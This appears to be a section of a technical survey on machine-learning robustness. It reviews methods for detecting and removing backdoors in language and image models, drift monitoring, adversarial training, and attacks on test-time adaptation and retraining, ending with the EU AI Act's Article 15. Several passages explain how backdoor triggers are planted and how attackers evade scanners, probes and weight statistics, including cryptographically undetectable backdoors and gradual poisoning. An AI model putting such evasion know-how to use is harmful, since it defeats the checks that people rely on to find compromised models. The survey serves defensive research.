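Text is harder to search for backdoor triggers than images are, because a defender can't adjust a word gradually and there are too many phrases to try. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners can find malicious code in a model's files but not a backdoor, which is behaviour the model has learned.

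Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the backdoored models in this study memorised poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
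2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signals. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the question, its next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

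The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves, following the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show that it would be practical for a large repository. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In a repository of 10,000 models, even a 2% rate would mean about 200 false alarms.

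The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that they mainly tested fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context. The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. They used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so other behaviours might need new ones.

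The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor. The samples were short and came without the formatting marker, so this did not test the full scanner. But memorisation can't help with a backdoor like Lazarus, which an attacker creates by editing neurons, because there are no poisoned examples to recover.

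*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers without running the suspect model. A statistic calculated from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The ranking failed on eight models that the attacker had trained to evade it. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so a defender who didn't know where to look would have picked the wrong token.

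Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the defender already knows the harmful action. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes on the model's activations

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to notice when it activates the backdoor. A linear probe takes the activations h, the numbers that a layer of the model computes for an input, and calculates a weighted sum:

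score = w · h

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and raises an alarm if this score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers derived the weights from pairs of short dialogues. In one pair, a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. Although these dialogues didn't mention the triggers or the planted behaviour, the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the models would misbehave.

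A probe has nothing to detect until a trigger arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor. The number of false alarms matters more than the AUC. If the threshold flags 1% of harmless requests, an operator with a million requests a day would have to check about 10,000 harmless ones, perhaps to find a single trigger.

The planted backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They cite Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which the same kind of probe did not work on a model that had learned from flawed rewards to mislead people. Nobody had directly trained that model to switch between good and bad behaviour, whereas models trained to do so may develop a clear internal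 signal that the probe can detect. In TrojAI's results, the method of planting a backdoor also significantly affected how well probes worked.

### With only the answers

A customer without the weights can try likely triggers, such as future dates, but is unlikely to guess a long, arbitrary phrase. Some methods therefore look for other effects of a backdoor on the model's answers.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image as it arrives by blending it with several clean ones. The model should give a mixture of answers for blends of an ordinary slide, but if the slide has the green square, it may answer "no tumour" every time because the square overrides everything else. This difference disappears if the attacker makes the trigger work only on certain kinds of slides. One of the TrojAI teams developed similar checks, which compare a model's responses to altered inputs with its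 normal range. These checks were more accurate when they assumed a particular type of trigger.

BAIT, the Purdue team's method for language models, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a backdoor makes a model output a fixed sentence, the start of that sentence strongly predicts the rest. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation across prompts. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, and its developers also tested it on models behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It doesn't work on backdoors without a fixed output, such as those that make a model write insecure code.

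Another method, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, since backdoored models seem to pick up such patterns more easily. The tester needs to know what behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both methods with their scanner on the models that repeat a fixed sentence:

| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
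|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |

BAIT often scored another string higher than the planted sentence, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The comparison may favour the scanner, because its developers ran the tests on backdoors they had planted themselves. It still shows that a detector can do worse on someone else's models than in its original evaluation, where BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98.

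### How detectors did on unfamiliar backdoors

TrojAI tested this problem more systematically by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. The Purdue team's round 2 detectors worked on round 2, slightly on round 3, and poorly on round 4. Its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

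Reese and colleagues count the last result as progress towards detectors that generalise. However, the team built those detectors after taking part in the earlier rounds. A company has to rely on a detector built before the attack, and the round 2 detectors are better evidence for that case.

The programme also tested detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official rounds. In a question-answering task, the median fall in the detectors' AUC was less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, all the official backdoors had worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors had perfect scores. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because a weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly.

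Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, but Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The perfect scores on the official models are consistent with this, because the programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

### Removing a backdoor

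Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest way to try to remove a backdoor, but the earlier experiments showed that it often leaves the response to the trigger in place. Selective Amnesia (SEAM), developed in TrojAI, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that the model forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed other leading methods on image and text tasks.

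**Pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. An attacker can evade it by placing the backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for ordinary inputs, so *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) fine-tunes the network after pruning it. In some cases the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

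Removing the neurons that detect a trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the switch. Disabling features in the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next, could stop it.

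TrojAI compared simple pruning with two uses of a separate network that monitors a classifier's activations: rejecting suspicious inputs and correcting the activations they produce. The monitoring network was trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored classifiers | Accuracy of clean classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
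| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because a defender who isn't sure whether a model has a backdoor may treat a clean one. After pruning, clean classifiers were right only about half the time. Correcting activations worked much better, but it required a large collection of similar backdoored models to learn from, and 7% of attacks still succeeded. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

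**Training against suspected triggers** teaches the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues added their reconstructed triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels, and retrained briefly. The attack success rate fell below 7% in all six of their backdoored networks. Without a good reconstruction, the training can backfire, as Hubinger and colleagues' adversarial training did when it made some models respond more narrowly to the exact trigger. That would also make later detection harder, because Microsoft's scanner works better when a partly correct trigger still activates the backdoor. It therefore makes sense to scan a model before trying to repair it.

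Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's internal activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, but does have to specify what counts as bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

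A backdoor can survive treatment even when the attack success rate afterwards is low. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) examined models after several standard repairs. The original trigger no longer worked, so retesting with it alone would have missed the backdoor. But the models still contained traces of the backdoor, and a slightly altered trigger could reactivate it.

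### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Let T be any efficient test, one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

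|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security setting increases.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker builds this check into the model, which gives the attacker's chosen answer if the input contains a valid signature and its normal answer otherwise. The attacker could hide the signature in tiny changes to the brightness of a slide's pixels. Someone who tests the model only by submitting inputs would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. If forging one takes about 2^128 attempts, it would take around 10^25 years at a million attempts per second.

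This result applies to any model, but only when testers can't see inside it. An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a simpler kind of model. That model passes inputs through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look random but have a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

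The first proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and the second assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve. Most cryptographers accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The theorem rules out a general test that can certify any finished model as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend the second construction to large language models. Checks on the training process are still possible. The second attack, for instance, requires the trainer to choose the random numbers, so a customer could prevent it by supplying those numbers and verifying that the trainer used them.

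In a later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer g(x) is a linear function of the input, with no constant term. Then for any r,

g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r)

To guard against a trigger in an input x, the defender draws r at random from a suitable distribution and runs the model on x + r and r instead of x. Each looks like a random input, so the attacker can't control what the model is run on. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each pair of outputs gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time. The median of 101 such results is almost certain to be right, whatever trigger x contains.

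The guarantee depends on the task, not the model, so it holds even for undetectable backdoors and the defender doesn't need the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove versions for polynomial functions and for another class with a simple mathematical structure. But the defender must know that the correct answers have such a structure. Nobody has shown this for tumour diagnosis, and adding random numbers to a slide would usually make it unreadable to both the model and a pathologist.

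## Which safeguards work in which settings

Most of the safeguards in the earlier sections were designed for one setting, but a released model can face all five. The table summarises what six common safeguards do in each setting.

| Safeguard | Natural flaws in training data | Natural shift in use | Poisoned training data | Adversarial inputs | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | Misses flaws that the test set shares | Misses it | Detects broad damage if the test set is clean, misses a chosen target | Misses them unless testers attack the model | Misses rare triggers |
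| Testing on data from new sites | Exposes shortcuts that fail there | Measures the loss at similar sites | Detects broad damage, misses a chosen target | Misses them unless testers attack the model | Misses rare triggers |
| Drift monitoring | Can reveal an unrepresentative sample, but not wrong labels | Detects changed inputs, but not changed answers | Misses it | Misses them if they are few | Misses rare triggers |
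| Adversarial training | Can weaken or strengthen a shortcut | Helps with some corruptions, often at a cost in accuracy | Not designed for it | Helps against attacks like those in training | Can fail, or make the trigger more exact |
| Data filtering | Removes some bad examples, but cannot supply missing ones | Little use, and may remove unusual examples that developers need | Stops crude poison, misses subtle poison | No protection | Works if the poisoned examples stand out |
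| Adapting the model in use | Can adjust to missing kinds of input, but not correct wrong labels | Often helps when only the inputs change | Not designed for it | Gives attackers a new route | Can create similar behaviour in a clean model |

The two testing rows differ only in the natural settings. Slides from a fourth hospital can show that the model relies on a shortcut or does worse on darker stain, but nobody chose those slides to make the model fail, and none of them has a green square.

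### What a drift test can detect

A two-sample drift test checks whether two sets of inputs, such as slides from the training set and slides from this month, could plausibly have come from the same distribution. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a data-testing tool, describes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the standard baseline. The test uses one measurement per slide, such as average brightness. For every value v, it compares the share of slides at or below v in the two sets, F_ref(v) and F_new(v), and takes the largest gap:

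D = max over v of |F_new(v) − F_ref(v)|

With n slides in each set, a gap above about 1.36 · √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap that large would occur about one time in 20 if nothing had changed.

Suppose brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 levels, and a new scanner lamp makes every slide 0.2 levels brighter. The classifier's answers stay the same, but the lamp creates a true gap of about 0.008. If an attacker puts the green square on 1 slide in 10,000, those slides can't change any share by more than 0.0001, whichever measurement the test uses.

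| Slides in each set | Gap needed for significance | Gap from the harmless lamp | Largest gap from the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |

With 100,000 slides in each set, the test will usually flag the lamp. It would need about 370 million slides in each set to detect a gap of 0.0001. As the sample grows, the test therefore flags harmless changes long before it detects the trigger.

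One of DataEval's tests measures how poorly a network trained on the reference data reconstructs new images. To limit alarms about very small shifts, the test caps the effective sample size at 75, however many inputs arrive, so the average error has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. But the cap can also hide a serious problem that affects few inputs. If 5% of slides come from a hospital with a very dark stain and their errors are 3 standard deviations higher, the overall average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the test would probably miss them.

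Detectors that score each input separately avoid this averaging. One method measures how far a slide's features are from those of the most similar training slides. It can detect a single triggered slide, but only if the green square affects the slide's features. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for probes, because ordinary slides vastly outnumber triggered ones.

Operators can also monitor the model's uncertainty instead of its inputs. This would not flag the lamp, because the lamp doesn't make the model less certain. But as DataEval notes, it misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. Attackers can often cause such errors, as Shafahi and colleagues did with poisoned photographs.

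### Predicting accuracy without labels

An operator who detects drift still needs to know whether the model has become less accurate. Several methods try to estimate this without new labels. One, average thresholded confidence, starts from labelled held-out slides. If the model gets 95% of those slides right, the method finds the confidence level that 95% of them exceed. If only 88% of the slides at a new hospital exceed that level, it predicts an accuracy of 88%. Another method measures how often different models give the same answer.

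*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted performance and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

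| Dataset | What changed | Effective methods, out of 10 | Correlation for thresholded confidence | Correlation for agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tumour slides from WILDS | Hospital | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
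| Waterbirds, worst group | Match between bird and background | 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work for synthetic corruptions but generally fail under natural shift. There were exceptions on both sides. The methods were effective in 24 of 40 cases across the four datasets of synthetic corruptions, and in 80 of 248 cases across the other 25 datasets. The researchers suggest that the methods did well on NICO++ because the shift there is mainly in the inputs, with little change in how inputs relate to labels.

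On the tumour slides, a developer who chose a model by how often it agreed with other models would have tended to choose one of the worse ones for the new hospital. Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence can also fail when the model relies on a shortcut. On CelebA, models that use gender as a shortcut confidently label blond men "not blond", so these estimates will be high for the group where the models do worst.

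A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly, so an operator can't infer how accurate a model is even from a correlation of 1. These methods may help an operator decide which sites to investigate first, but the operator still needs labelled slides from those sites to measure accuracy.

### Whether resistance to attack carries over

Developers usually test adversarially trained models on data like the training data, with an attack like the one used in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models with each of these changed separately. The models were tested first on new or corrupted photographs under the usual kind of attack, then on the usual photographs under six other attacks, including larger pixel changes, shifts in colour and slight distortions of shape.

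The table shows the average loss in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. It also shows a predicted ceiling, the accuracy Li and colleagues would expect from a model that made no errors under the original attack on the original data.

| Models trained on | Loss when the data change | Loss when the attack changes | Ceiling when the data change | Ceiling when the attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
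| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attacks | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on the standard ℓ∞ test classified 70.7% of attacked photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 44.4% when the photographs changed and to 35.8% when the attack changed. One of the weakest models in the published ranking fell from 43.3% to 25.3% and 24.8%, respectively. Models that did better on the standard test usually lost more percentage points under these changes, but were often still more accurate.

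The ceilings come from straight lines fitted to existing models, similar to those Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. For most changes in data, the line explained more than 90% of the variation between models, but extending it from about 70% to 100% is riskier. Li and colleagues found that the models that departed from the line under some shifts were mostly strong, so better methods might exceed the ceilings.

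The standard test was a poorer guide to unfamiliar attacks. A model's resistance to ℓ∞ changes predicted its resistance to larger ℓ∞ changes well, but barely predicted its resistance to some attacks that distort an image's shape. One training method ranked 70th on the standard test but third when Li and colleagues averaged results over changed data and changed attacks. Another fell from 22nd to 57th, partly because random noise cut its accuracy under attack by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

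Training for natural shift did not protect models from attacks either. CARD-Deck, a leading defence against common corruptions, did very well until someone attacked it:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Original data | Shifted data | Original data under attack | Shifted data under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

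The networks differ in design, so the training methods may not explain all of the difference between the rows. But a developer who looked only at the first two columns would choose CARD-Deck, and an attacker could then make nearly all of its answers wrong.

### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

Adversarial training teaches a model to rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change, but those features may not predict the diagnosis at another hospital. For example, a large scanner mark is hard to erase with small pixel changes, but it stops being predictive at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

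Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed when this happens. In their main case, each example has a core feature, which always points to the right label, and a shortcut, which agrees with the label on a share ζ of the training examples. Each feature follows a normal distribution centred on μ or −μ. Its separability, which measures how easily a classifier can tell the two centres apart, is

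m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where Σ is the covariance of the feature. For a single measurement with a variance of 1, m is simply μ².

Researchers trained a linear classifier, altered every training example to lower that classifier's confidence in the right label, and trained a new classifier on the altered examples. They then compared both classifiers on unaltered data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time.

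Suppose the tissue feature is centred on 1, the scanner mark is centred on 3, and the attack can move each value by 0.5. On most slides, the attack cuts the tissue signal by half, from 1 to 0.5, but the mark by only a sixth, from 3 to 2.5, so the new classifier relies more on the mark. If the two centres were swapped, it would rely more on the tissue.

In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the effect on accuracy without the shortcut depended on three things:

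- With a strong shortcut that was easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes could lower accuracy.
- With a strong shortcut but a core feature that was easier to separate, ℓ∞ changes could raise it.
- With a moderate shortcut, small ℓ∞ changes could raise it for a wide range of separabilities.

Moayeri and colleagues had earlier described a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, and these results show exceptions. The evidence comes from linear classifiers and artificial data. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they recalculated the attack at every training step, but they note that separability is hard to measure in real data. A developer can instead measure worst-group accuracy before and after adversarial training.

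Robustness to natural shift and robustness to attack improve together when natural shift damages the same fragile features that an attacker exploits. Li and colleagues point to evidence that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted photographs. They also found that it made accuracy under noise easier to predict from the standard test. The two goals conflict when a shortcut still works under attack, or when adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs more than it raises accuracy on shifted ones.

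### Models that adapt to incoming data

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the inputs it receives in use, so the model can adapt to natural shift without waiting for labels. But one user's inputs can then change the answers other users get.

Many image networks standardise their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. An ordinary model keeps the averages it learned in training, while an adapting model recalculates them from each batch of new images. This helps if, for example, a darker stain has changed every slide in the batch.

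Suppose one internal value averages 2 across a batch of 200 slides, with a standard deviation of 1. A patient's slide has a value of 3, which normalizes to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. An attacker replaces ten of the other slides with images with a value of 32. The batch average rises to 3.5 and the standard deviation to about 6.6, so the patient's value becomes (3 − 3.5)/6.6, or about −0.08. If the next layer ignores negative values, this signal from the patient's slide disappears, even though the attacker never altered that slide.

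In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) used gradients to design images that exploit this effect to make the model give another user's image a particular wrong label. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, they succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on corrupted ImageNet photographs, depending on the adaptation method, and in 23% to 26% on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. In another test, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet photographs from 47.8% to 79.0%.

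These attackers knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outsider would rarely have either advantage, because the parameters keep changing and a cloud service hides one user's inputs from another. Under assumptions it describes as realistic, the paper finds adaptation more robust than earlier work had suggested, though it also presents stronger attacks for that setting. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that, on laboratory benchmarks, attackers without access to a clean model's training can use adaptation to make it behave as if it had a backdoor.

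One defence mixes the batch averages with those from training. In the example, the training average is 2 and the attack raises the batch average to 3.5. Giving the training average 60% of the weight lowers the result to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.6, so the patient's value of 3 stays above average. But the model then adjusts for only 40% of a genuine shift in the average. Wu and colleagues found that this weighting, combined with an adversarially trained model, reduced the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20% on ImageNet. An attack with more malicious images could still succeed.

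An operator could also process each hospital's slides in a separate batch, so that an outsider's images can't affect them. Methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the problem entirely, but Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse.

### Retraining on users' data

Retraining on users' data helps a model follow changes in the correct answers as well as in the inputs, but it also lets users supply training data. In the earlier example of a tumour classifier with one measurement, ten mislabelled slides raised the threshold from 4 to 4.32. An attacker who can submit slides and corrections could add two mislabelled slides a month instead. If the laboratory adds no other slides, the threshold rises by about 0.06 or 0.07 each month and reaches 4.32 after five months. Each monthly rise could easily pass for ordinary drift. Genuine new slides would slow the attack, but an attacker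 who can query the updated model can see how much further the threshold has to move.

When the fourth hospital joins, its darker slides look unusual to a data filter, but the model needs them. A strict filter may remove them along with poisoned data, while a loose one may let both through. Someone has to check where the unusual slides came from and whether their labels are right.

The laboratory can also test every update on a fixed set of slides with trusted labels and keep the previous version in case the update is worse. This protects against broad damage, but not against an attack on one patient. Limiting how many slides each user can contribute can help against such an attack. In the earlier example of voting among 60 models, adding up to 14 slides could not change the answer for one patient. If no user can contribute more than ten slides in total, one attacker can't change that answer,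 but two attackers working together might.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both natural and adversarial problems in high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A model that passes its tests at release and then fails under a new stain could therefore fall short of this requirement.

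Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would cover a classifier that retrains on its own wrong answers. An attacker who corrupts the data fits better under paragraph 5, which concerns unauthorised third parties. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It doesn't name backdoors, but they can enter through poisoned data or a pretrained component.

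The article does not set a minimum accuracy, a perturbation budget or a number of attack attempts. Developers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the technical standards that would fill in the details. The choice of test in those standards will matter because, for example, a model could pass a test that required only resistance to small ℓ∞ changes on held-out data and still do badly under the unfamiliar attacks and shifted photographs in Li and colleagues' tests.
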